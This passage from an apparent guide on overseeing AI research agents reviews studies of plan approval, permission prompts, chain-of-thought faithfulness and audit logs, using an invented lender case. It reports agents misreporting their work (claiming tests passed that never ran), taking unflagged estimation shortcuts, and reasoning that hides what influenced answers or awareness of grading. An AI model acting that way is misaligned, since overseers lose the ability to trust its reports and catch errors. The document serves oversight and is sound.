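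### The lender's plan before and after review

In the lender's case, the agent might have proposed this plan:

1. Review the group's accounts and public information.
2. Calculate total group debt from the subsidiaries' accounts.
3. Compare debt with earnings.
4. Write a report with citations.

Every step is sensible, and the second points to the right documents. An analyst could approve the plan in seconds. However, the plan does not require the agent to open all five sets of accounts, and it includes no instructions for when one is missing. The six-step review would produce a plan closer to the one in the right-hand column below.

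| Part of the plan | Weak version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Total group debt, with no date | What did the parent and its five subsidiaries owe lenders outside the group on 31 December 2025, and how does that compare with the group's 2025 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation? |
| Sources | "The subsidiaries' accounts" | The audited 2025 accounts of the parent and of each subsidiary, listed by name |
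| Method | "Calculate" | Record each company's outside debt with a page reference, leave out loans between group companies, and add the six figures. Do not estimate any of them |
| Exclusions | None given | Unpaid supplier invoices, unused credit lines and borrowing after the year end, which the analyst will review separately |
| Stopping rule | None given | Finish only when all six figures have a page reference |
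| Points to come back | None given | Stop and ask if any accounts are missing, cover a different period or do not separate outside debt from loans within the group |

The corrected plan cannot force the agent to open every file, but it makes a shortcut much easier to notice. Multiplying one subsidiary's debt by five plainly breaches the corrected plan, whereas the weak version arguably allows it as a way to calculate the total from "the subsidiaries' accounts". The report would also have to show a figure for each subsidiary, so if the agent took this shortcut, the analyst would find either four figures without page references or €40 million listed five times.

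Writing this plan takes longer than approving the weak one. A lender that makes many loans of the same kind could keep it as a template and change only the names, dates and exclusions.

### An experiment with sound and flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an agent's work when they can edit its plan, approve its steps or both. The study recruited 347 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding those who failed attention checks and four who had produced mostly poor plans.

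Each person did six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The tasks were to exchange currency, pay a credit card debt, book a television repair, set alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. All of them were simulated and involved no real money.

The agent first wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. The researchers divided the participants into four groups:

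- 63 people let the agent plan and act automatically.
- 64 people took the agent's plan as it was but supervised each action. They could accept it, give feedback or specify a different one.
- 61 people could edit the plan, after which the agent acted automatically.
- 60 people could edit the plan and also supervised each action.

The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered all the requirements with every necessary detail. The agent's original plans were flawed for the currency, credit card and repair tasks and scored 5 for the other three. People in a pilot study had also rated the tasks with flawed plans as riskier, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a bad plan from the effect of higher stakes.

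In the table, the first score for edited plans is for the group with automatic actions, and the second is for the group that supervised actions. The last four columns give the share of tasks with a correct final result.

| Task | Original plan | Edited plan | Fully automatic | Supervised actions only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 / 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
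| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 / 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 / 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 / 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 / 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan clearly helped in only one task, the currency exchange. The original plan put two transactions under one main step, but the software allowed only one action per main step, so it never carried out the second. Some participants split the step in two and got the right result, but about nine in ten people who could edit the plan still ended with a wrong one.

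On average, editing made all three sound plans and the repair plan worse. Part of this comes from the scale, because a plan that already scores 5 can only stay the same or fall. But in the alarm task, the share of correct results was also significantly lower among people who could edit the plan.

How people edited the plans may explain some of the damage. They used the delete button 394 times, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one. Deleting a step also removed everything listed under it, and some participants asked for an undo button. Others found the plans too detailed, but the agent needed those details to carry out the actions, so people trying to remove clutter may have deleted necessary instructions.

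The trip to Japan shows the opposite problem, a sound plan that the agent carried out badly. The plan called for the user to choose between itineraries, but when actions were automatic, the agent chose for the user and usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. Supervising the actions significantly improved the results, although most people still missed the mistake. Requiring the agent to check with the user is of little use if the software lets it continue without an answer.

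Across all groups, 717 tasks had a plan that scored 5, and 235 of them still ended with a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong, such as a value. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Plans that scored 1 or 2 led to a correct result only 1.8% of the time.

### Why editing did not improve trust

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a plan that scored 5 or distrusted one that scored lower. Calibrated trust averaged 0.51 in the fully automatic group and 0.50 in each of the others. Since three of the six original plans were sound, a participant who trusted all six without reading them would also have scored 0.50.

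This measure is strict. The credit card plan lacked a step but still led to a correct result in 78% of the fully automatic cases, so trusting it was not foolish. The currency plan is better evidence of misplaced trust. It never worked in its original form, but 89% of the fully automatic group and 80% of those who supervised only actions trusted it.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted flawed plans because the plans looked right. They had a clear structure and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I do not find any space for improvement." The flaws were also hard to see in the text because they concerned how the software would carry it out. A reader had to know that each main step allowed only one action, or that the payment tool needed a full card number, not just the last five digits. A tutorial covered the format, and participants could look up the available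 actions, but not everyone connected this information to the flaws in the plans.

This would explain how editing could repair a plan without improving trust. People could fix flaws they noticed, but editing did not help them judge a plan in which they noticed none.

Workload was also higher when people took part in both stages. On a standard workload questionnaire, editing plans significantly affected mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while supervising actions affected effort and how well people felt they had performed. People who edited plans were less confident in them, and people who supervised actions were less confident in the execution. The trust results don't show that confidence fell mainly for flawed plans, which would have made the drop useful. Trust in the final outcome was no better calibrated, at 0.64 to 0.66 in every group.

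These results probably understate what a professional could do. A credit analyst knows far more about group debt than the participants knew about the agent's tools, and current models follow simple instructions much more reliably than GPT-3.5-turbo. But expertise does not remove automation bias, and the analyst has the same difficulty with a plan that reads well but leaves the agent free to take a shortcut.

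A better format may help reviewers focus on the substance of a plan. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review one plan in Waypoint and another in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With Waypoint, more of the developers' requests concerned what the software should do and how to verify it, and fewer concerned how the plan was presented. The developers took longer and reported feeling more in control. They also felt readier to accept the work the agent proposed, which is an improvement only if the plans were good.

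### Approving one step at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The gap suggests that users see a plan as something to decide on, but see a prompt as an interruption. The rates alone do not show how well users review either one, because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval, and users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds. Plan rejection is also not always this common. Felder and colleagues cite another software tool in which engineers approved 82% of the plans.

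Anthropic also ran a controlled test to measure directly whether people detect dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

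The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while they stopped only six that it allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did not get worse. People's loss of attention under repeated requests is often called approval fatigue. One practitioner interviewed by Felder and colleagues described learning to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

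There are good reasons not to apply these figures directly to professional research. They come from coding work, and Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. The harm was also graded by a model.

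The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about protection from malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that run a live service.

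The larger difficulty for a research agent is that auto mode is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The lender's agent made a different kind of mistake when it read one subsidiary's accounts and multiplied by five, so auto mode would probably not have stopped it.

Human approval of every step would not have been a dependable safeguard either. A prompt to run the calculation might have shown the analyst the multiplication, but it would have been one request among many. In a run of the average length that Fei and colleagues recorded, the analyst would have passed 50 prompts just over halfway through. Skipping the four sets of accounts would not have triggered a prompt, because an agent does not ask permission to leave a file unread.

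Step approval works better when requests are rare and each one needs a real decision. A lender could reserve it for sending information outside the firm, buying access to a database, or replacing a missing figure with an estimate. Approval for estimates would have mattered most in this case, but the software would need a reliable way to recognise them. Otherwise the lender would again depend on the agent to ask for approval.

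### What experienced users do

People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

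Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of oversight. Beginners approve each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions rose, whereas one would expect them to fall if experienced users had stopped paying attention.

The figures can also be read less favorably. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight and notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Many interruptions were also not corrections. In a sample of 500,000 classified by Claude, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced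 users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

On balance, the data do not look like simple complacency, but they do not show better supervision either, because Anthropic measured only how often people stepped in, not how many errors each group caught or missed. The active monitoring that Anthropic describes may not be typical, since the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work.

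The favourable reading is also harder to apply outside software. Anthropic notes that people can test code by running it, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. A credit analyst who stops approving steps may see nothing unusual in a flawed report, whereas a developer can still see a program fail.

Anthropic uses these findings to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its test of permission prompts supports it, at least for long sessions. A professional who stops approving each step still needs other safeguards, such as a precise plan, a few enforced stopping points and a later check of the work.

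### Which errors plan approval can catch

Plan approval is best at catching scope errors, because the plan shows how the agent has interpreted the question. A lawyer who needs the law as it stood in March 2023 can check whether the plan includes that date. This works only if the plan states the question precisely. A plan to "research the limitation period" could refer to either the old law or the new one.

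Approving the plan can also catch a flawed method before the agent uses it. If an agent proposes to test the ten largest invoices, an auditor can require a random sample instead. The lender's error was different because the plan was acceptable and the agent took the shortcut later. The corrected plan would have forbidden the shortcut, but the analyst would still have had to check whether the agent complied.

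A reviewer may catch omissions in a plan before approving it, but cannot catch those the agent makes later while carrying it out. For example, a clinician may notice that a plan for a drug-safety summary leaves out an important trial database, but cannot tell from the plan that the agent will find a trial showing liver damage and then drop it from the summary.

Source errors and misreports arise only after approval, because at the planning stage the agent has usually written no claims and has no finished work to describe. The plan can still help expose a misreport later, because the reviewer can compare the planned steps with the record of what the agent did.

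## Reading the agent's visible reasoning

An agent can still take a shortcut halfway through an approved plan, and the first sign may appear in its visible reasoning. A credit analyst might read there that the agent had opened one set of accounts and decided to estimate the rest.

Reading an agent's visible reasoning helps only if the text reflects what led the agent to its answer and the professional notices the agent's mistakes. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately. Both also depend on how much of the reasoning the professional can see, and most commercial products show less than the agent wrote.

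### What appears on the screen

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents also do so between actions. Developers call this text a chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. A professional may see this text in one of three forms:

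- **Raw reasoning** is the full text as the model wrote it.
- **A summary** is a shorter version. At Anthropic, a different model writes it.
- **A progress note** is a brief message about what the agent has just found or will do next.

Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning through these settings. On its latest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, even the summary stays hidden unless the company that builds the research tool turns it on. Anthropic is also testing a setting that shows only short progress updates between actions. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, describes a similar arrangement in which developers can't see the raw reasoning but can request a summary, and the agent sends "commentary" messages before it uses a tool. Developers who use Google's models can turn on "thought summaries", according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Agno's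 *Deep Research Streaming (Interactions)*, a guide from a maker of agent software, shows that Google's Deep Research agent can send these summaries while it works.

Some other models expose the raw text of their reasoning, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 (Conklin and North, 2026, *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*). OpenAI's gpt-oss, which firms can run on their own computers, does too, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* notes that the company's hosted models do not.

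These are settings for developers, so a bank or law firm that buys a finished product sees only what the vendor chooses to show. It should ask the vendor which form the text takes and whether the product stores it. In a June 2026 post, McCanna, a user of Claude Code, described opening the stored logs to inspect the agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature with no text. Anthropic holds the key. A firm that looks for the reasoning only after something has gone wrong may therefore have nothing to read. McCanna advises users to know this before they promise anyone an audit trail.

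Asking the agent to copy its reasoning into the report may not work, because Anthropic's newer models can refuse such requests. The firm can still require the report to list its sources, assumptions and calculations, but that list needs the same checks as the rest of the report.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

Reasoning is faithful when it reflects the factors that actually produced the answer. Researchers usually do not know what those factors were, so they plant one. The test has four steps:

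1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. If the model switches to option C, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. A low rate means that the model's reasoning often fails to mention a hint that influenced its answer. It does not mean that hints easily sway the model, because the rate excludes questions on which the model ignored the hint.

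The best-known results come from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which measured how often models' reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other three-quarters of Claude's cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned why the answer changed. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long, careful-looking explanation was not a sign of faithfulness.

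Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The 25% figure therefore describes raw text. Someone who uses a newer Claude model reads a summary of text that may already be incomplete. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a faithfulness test on the raw text cannot show whether the summary includes a brief remark about an assumption.

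### Results on newer models

Young ran a similar test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Five of the hints added text to the question, and the sixth rearranged the options. The text hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

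An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, produced these figures. It had to decide whether the reasoning showed that the answer depended on the hint. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other AI judges. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, second method |
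|---|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label listed this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the expert's opinion. Nearly all of the reasoning contained a word such as "professor", but the judge found that only about half presented the answer as depending on the professor's view. A professional reader faces the same difficulty, because an agent may write that it has "considered management's forecast" when the forecast decided the result.

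DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the 69.7% figure is weak evidence of a large improvement on the 2025 results. No person labelled the answers in Young's study, so it cannot show which of its two methods is more accurate. The differences between models within the study are better evidence, and they are large enough to matter when a firm chooses a product.

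The lowest rates in the judge's column are for the hints that most resemble ordinary instructions. An analyst who mentions that last year's debt ratio was 2.5, or a junior lawyer who adds that the partner expects the claim to be out of time, gives the agent such a hint. If the hint influences the result, the agent's reasoning may not show that influence. The safest response is to leave the expected answer out of the request.

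Research runs differ from these tests in ways that could raise or lower the rate. A model can change its answer to a multiple-choice question without writing down any steps, while an agent that adds up several sets of accounts probably needs to write out more of its working. But a long run also exposes the agent to many more influences that it might not mention.

Young also compared the reasoning with the answer the user would see. A simple word search found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognised. Brevity may explain part of it, since the instructions asked for exactly one option and a short answer leaves little room for explanation. Either way, the result supports reading the reasoning as well as the report.

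An agent's visible reasoning may also have had no effect on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found cases of "Reasoning Theater", in which a model settled on an answer early but kept writing as if it were still working out the question. A professional could mistake this text for a thorough investigation.

Evidence on the newest commercial models is thinner, partly because outsiders cannot see their raw reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as summarised by the vendor Digital Applied (2026), describes coding exercises in which the model had a strong incentive to game the grading. About 24% of training episodes contained signs that the model was aware of being graded. It almost never wrote this down, and Anthropic detected it only with tools that inspect the model's internal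 activity. Because the percentage comes from training on code, it is weak evidence about credit memos, but it does show that hidden influences persisted after the 2025 models.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. It uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes ordinary mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, and names financial services as a high-stakes setting. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

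AISI is mainly concerned with agents that act against their instructions, often monitored by another AI model rather than a person. Its warning still matters to a firm that relies on visible reasoning, because a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing the product's appearance. The new model's visible reasoning may be less informative than the old one's, and the firm would have to test it again to find out.

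### Whether readers notice mistakes

Even faithful reasoning does little for a reader who overlooks the flaw in it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* with 800 people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

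The researchers began with sound reasoning and then made one kind of change to some of it:

- *Omission:* they removed an important premise or step.
- *Contradiction:* they made one part conflict with another.
- *Hallucination:* they added a detail that was not in the picture or description.

They also varied the tone from hesitant to confident and made half of the verdicts wrong. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

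| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed three in ten contradictions and six in ten omissions. These figures somewhat overstate how well they detected errors, because participants only had to answer yes or no, and some may have been right for the wrong reason. When the reasoning was sound, 15.5% still reported an error, and omissions raised that rate by only 24 percentage points.

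Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

Participants who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), as were those who trusted the system more, with a stronger correlation (−0.45). Participants who were shown flawed reasoning and missed the flaw had an average agreement of 4.08, close to the 4.21 for sound reasoning. Those who noticed the flaw averaged 3.30.

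This does not prove that agreement makes people careless, because everyone answered the question about errors first, and finding an error is a good reason to disagree with the verdict. Park and colleagues accept that their results do not establish the cause. The practical danger exists either way, since people who missed the flaw relied on the answer almost as if the reasoning had been sound. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the participant missed it and reported high agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other errors.

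Tone also affected how often participants reported an error. With hesitant wording, 50.4% reported one, compared with 40.5% when the text used phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording did not make people agree more or report more trust.

Credit analysts and lawyers would probably do better than the study's participants on material they know. The participants were not experts, each saw only one item, and moral questions often have no agreed answer to check against. But professionals also face difficulties the study did not reproduce, such as deadlines and far longer texts.

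Hardly any studies directly compare how professionals perform with and without seeing the agent's reasoning. Conklin and North are comparing ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and a workspace that links each conclusion to the text behind it. They plan to record how often people accept incorrect advice and reject correct advice, which are the right measures, but they are recruiting general chatbot users and have not yet reported results. The earlier studies they review are not encouraging. In one, highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive. In another, people rated the experience more highly but performed no better.

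### How much weight the text can bear

The two problems compound, so a control that works most of the time at each stage can still miss more than half of the errors. Suppose that 20 of an agent's reports depend on an unsupported assumption, and that the reasoning mentions it in 70% of them, roughly the average in Young's test. A reader could then find the assumption in 14 reports. If readers notice it in two thirds of those, about the rate for contradictions and hallucinations in Park and colleagues' study, they catch about nine of the 20 and miss about 11. The two rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

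Catching nine errors is still useful, particularly if the report itself gives no sign of them. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend monitoring a model's reasoning on similar grounds in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They focus on models that intend to misbehave, and consider monitoring imperfect, possibly fragile, and useful alongside other safeguards. For a professional, the reasoning may reveal an assumption that later appears as a figure in the report, a doubt that the report leaves out, or the point where the agent abandoned the agreed method. In the runs that Fei and colleagues studied, agents often identified a critical flaw and then reported the conclusion unchanged, so there are warnings to find.

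Statements in an agent's visible reasoning are much better evidence than omissions. If an agent writes that it assumed the subsidiaries had equal debts, the analyst has a specific reason to check that assumption, whatever else influenced the figure. The analyst can infer very little from reasoning that mentions no assumptions, and even less when reading only a summary of it.

The agent's visible reasoning is also more useful for catching some errors than others. An agent often restates the question at the start, so a reviewer can spot a scope error within minutes. A method error may appear as a decision to substitute one measure for another. The reasoning cannot establish that a citation supports a claim, because the agent may have misread the source. It also cannot prove that the agent opened a file. The separate record of actions is stronger evidence of that.

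### A procedure for reading

Reviewers can sensibly use the text to decide where to look, without treating any of it as confirmation. Reading every word of raw reasoning is rarely practical. The models in Young's study typically wrote between about 800 and 3,800 tokens (fragments of words) for a single multiple-choice question. An agent that wrote 800 tokens at each of 92 steps would produce around 55,000 words.

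1. **Find out what kind of text it is.** If it is a summary or a progress note, assume that details are missing.
2. **List what the work had to include.** Take this from the approved plan, before reading the agent's conclusion. The list gives the reader something to compare the text with, which is the best available defence against omissions.
3. **Search for choices and doubts.** Useful words include "assume", "similar", "estimate", "instead", "could not find" and "skip". Confident wording deserves the same attention as hesitant wording.
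4. **Turn each finding into a check outside the text.** The check should name a document to open, a calculation to repeat or an action to confirm in the record.
5. **Check the figures that matter even if nothing stands out.** A clean reading should not remove a check that the professional would otherwise have made.

The second step has some indirect support. Park and colleagues asked AI models to look for flaws in the reasoning. The models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question and 79% when the question described the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. Nobody has shown that a list of error types helps human readers as much, but making one takes only a few minutes.

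### The lender's run

In the lender's case, the agent multiplied one subsidiary's debt by five. What the analyst could learn from the agent's reasoning depends on how the product displays it. The examples below are invented.

| Form | What the analyst might read | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | "One set of accounts open. The subsidiaries are similar in size, so assume €40 million each. Total €200 million." | The debt in the other four sets of accounts |
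| Summary | "Calculated group debt of €200 million from the subsidiaries' accounts." | The figure and page reference for each company |
| Progress note | "Group debt complete. Now comparing it with earnings." | The whole debt calculation |

Searching the raw text for "assume" or "similar" finds the problem immediately. The same search finds nothing in the summary, which reads like a description of the correct method. The analyst can still catch the problem there by using their list, because the corrected plan called for six figures and the summary contains only a total. The progress note contains even less, so the analyst has to check the calculation from the beginning.

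All three checks lead to the subsidiaries' accounts, where the analyst would find the true total of €320 million.

The reasoning would have been less helpful if the analyst had mentioned in the request that last year's ratio was 2.5. The agent might have accepted the estimate partly because it produced the same ratio, but mentioned only the subsidiaries' similar size in its reasoning. An analyst who found that argument reasonable and expected a ratio of 2.5 would have had two reasons to accept the estimate without checking further. Opening the accounts would still have exposed the error, because the analyst wouldn't need to know why the agent made the error to find it there.

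## Reconstructing the work from the audit trail

The audit trail can show which accounts the agent opened if the software records every action as it happens. A professional can then work backwards from a figure in the report to the documents and calculations behind it. How well this works depends on what the software keeps and how it organises the record.

### Why the report is not a record

A finished report often describes the work as well as the findings, so a busy reader may treat it as a record of both. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final messages with the logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 sessions from real developers. On average, the final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions.

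Some of this is unavoidable, because a typical session contained 59 actions and a typical message made four claims. Claims with no matching action are more worrying. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. Another wrote that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no such step.

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found a supporting action for only 36. They had picked the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so the share of claims without support is not a general error rate. An AI judge with access to the same logs accepted 66. A firm that wants a model to compare reports with logs should first test the model against human checks.

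Reports also tended to present the work in an order closer to the plan than to the log when an agent had departed from its plan, though they matched the work when the agent had followed it. This comparison is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six broad types, and it covers only coding. But it suggests that a report can follow an approved plan step by step even when the work did not. A lawyer who approved the plan may then wrongly take the report as confirmation that the agent followed it.

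### What the record should contain

Legal duties to keep logs are rarely detailed, so a firm has to decide what to record. Recent research systems record fairly similar information. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that adds one line to a log for each action. The line gives the tool and its inputs, the time, the run, the model, and the files the action read and wrote. It also includes a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they change.

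*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that a log of prompts, outputs, tool calls and timestamps is necessary but not sufficient. It proposes also recording the intermediate products, the results of any checks on them, the choices between alternatives, the points where a person redirected the work, and the evidence for each claim. The list below adapts these proposals to professional research.

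| Item | What to keep | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Request and plan | The instructions, attached files and every version of the plan | Whether the agent worked on the right question |
| Model and settings | The model version, the available tools and the limits on them | Whether the firm had tested this version |
| Actions | Every search, tool call and error, with inputs, result and time | What the agent looked for and what came back |
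| Documents | A copy or fingerprint of each file and web page the agent read | Whether the agent opened a source, and whether the source has changed since |
| Calculations | The formula or code, its inputs and its output | How the agent reached a figure |
| Drafts | Each version of the working files and the report | When a figure changed or a warning disappeared |
| Checks | Each test or comparison the agent ran, with its result | Whether anything supports a statement such as "reconciled" |
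| Human actions | Who approved, edited or redirected the work, when, and what they had in front of them | Which version a person approved |
| Links | The connection from each claim to its evidence and calculation | Where to start checking |

The records a firm should keep also depend on whether it only wants to inspect the work or may have to repeat it. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which describes another research workbench, notes that inspection needs relationships a reader can locate, while repeating a calculation needs the original inputs and the conditions it ran under. For web research, the firm needs to keep copies of the pages the agent read, because a fingerprint can prove that a page has changed since then but can't be used to recover the earlier version.

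It also matters who writes the record. Ding and colleagues point out that many systems rely on the agent to produce the log and compare it with the report, which agents rarely do unprompted. In K-Dense BYOK, separate software observes each action and adds it to the log without changing earlier lines. Such protection may be uncommon. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed did not establish that altered records would be detected.

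When the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor may hold much of this material. Passi and Singh advise firms to obtain access to logs, a retention period and a right to independent review before they adopt a product, because they would otherwise depend on the vendor's goodwill after an incident.

### From a list of events to provenance

A log can contain everything in the first eight rows of the table and still be hard to use, because it lists events in time order, such as the agent opening a file, running a search, running a calculation and writing a paragraph. A reviewer works backward from a sentence in the report to whatever supports it. Provenance is the recorded link between that sentence and its support.

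Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, make the same distinction between seeing what an agent did and being able to audit it. Their system runs alongside an agent and turns its log into a map of the work. Four of the links on the map matter most for a professional:

- *Uses* connects an action to the document or data it took as input.
- *Produces* connects an action to the file, table or figure it created.
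- *Checked by* connects a result to a later test of it.
- *Supports* connects evidence to a claim.

A reviewer who doubts a claim can follow these links back to the original document. If no link connects a figure to a check, the record contains no evidence that the agent checked it.

The records in the map deserve more trust than the links between them, because ordinary software copies the records from the session, while an AI model reads them and draws the links. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the records as evidence and the links as interpretation, and they let the reviewer open the record behind each link. They demonstrate LEDGER on two example sessions, which show how it works but not how many more errors a reviewer would catch with it.

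Most professionals will not have such a map. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust*, existing systems often record sources or tool calls, but few connect them to individual claims. No benchmark in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain from claim to evidence. For now, reviewers usually have to trace at least the most important claims to their evidence by hand.

### Tracing the €200 million figure

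Suppose the log of the lender's run has 92 entries, about the average number of steps that Fei and colleagues recorded. These invented entries are the ones that matter:

| Entry | Action | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Search the document store for 2025 accounts | "2025 accounts" | A list of five files, one for each subsidiary |
| 15 | Open a file | Accounts of subsidiary A | Debt of €40 million on page 31 |
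| 22 | Run a calculation | 40 × 5 | 200 |
| 23 | Run a calculation | 200 ÷ 80 | 2.5 |
| 81 | Write the section on debt | Earlier results | "Total group debt is €200 million" |

The analyst can trace the figure in seven steps:

1. **Find where the claim entered the report.** This is entry 81, which cites the accounts of subsidiary A.
2. **Find the calculation.** A search of the log for "200" leads to entry 22.
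3. **Identify each input.** The 40 came from entry 15. The 5 is the number of subsidiaries, and no document supports using it as a multiplier.
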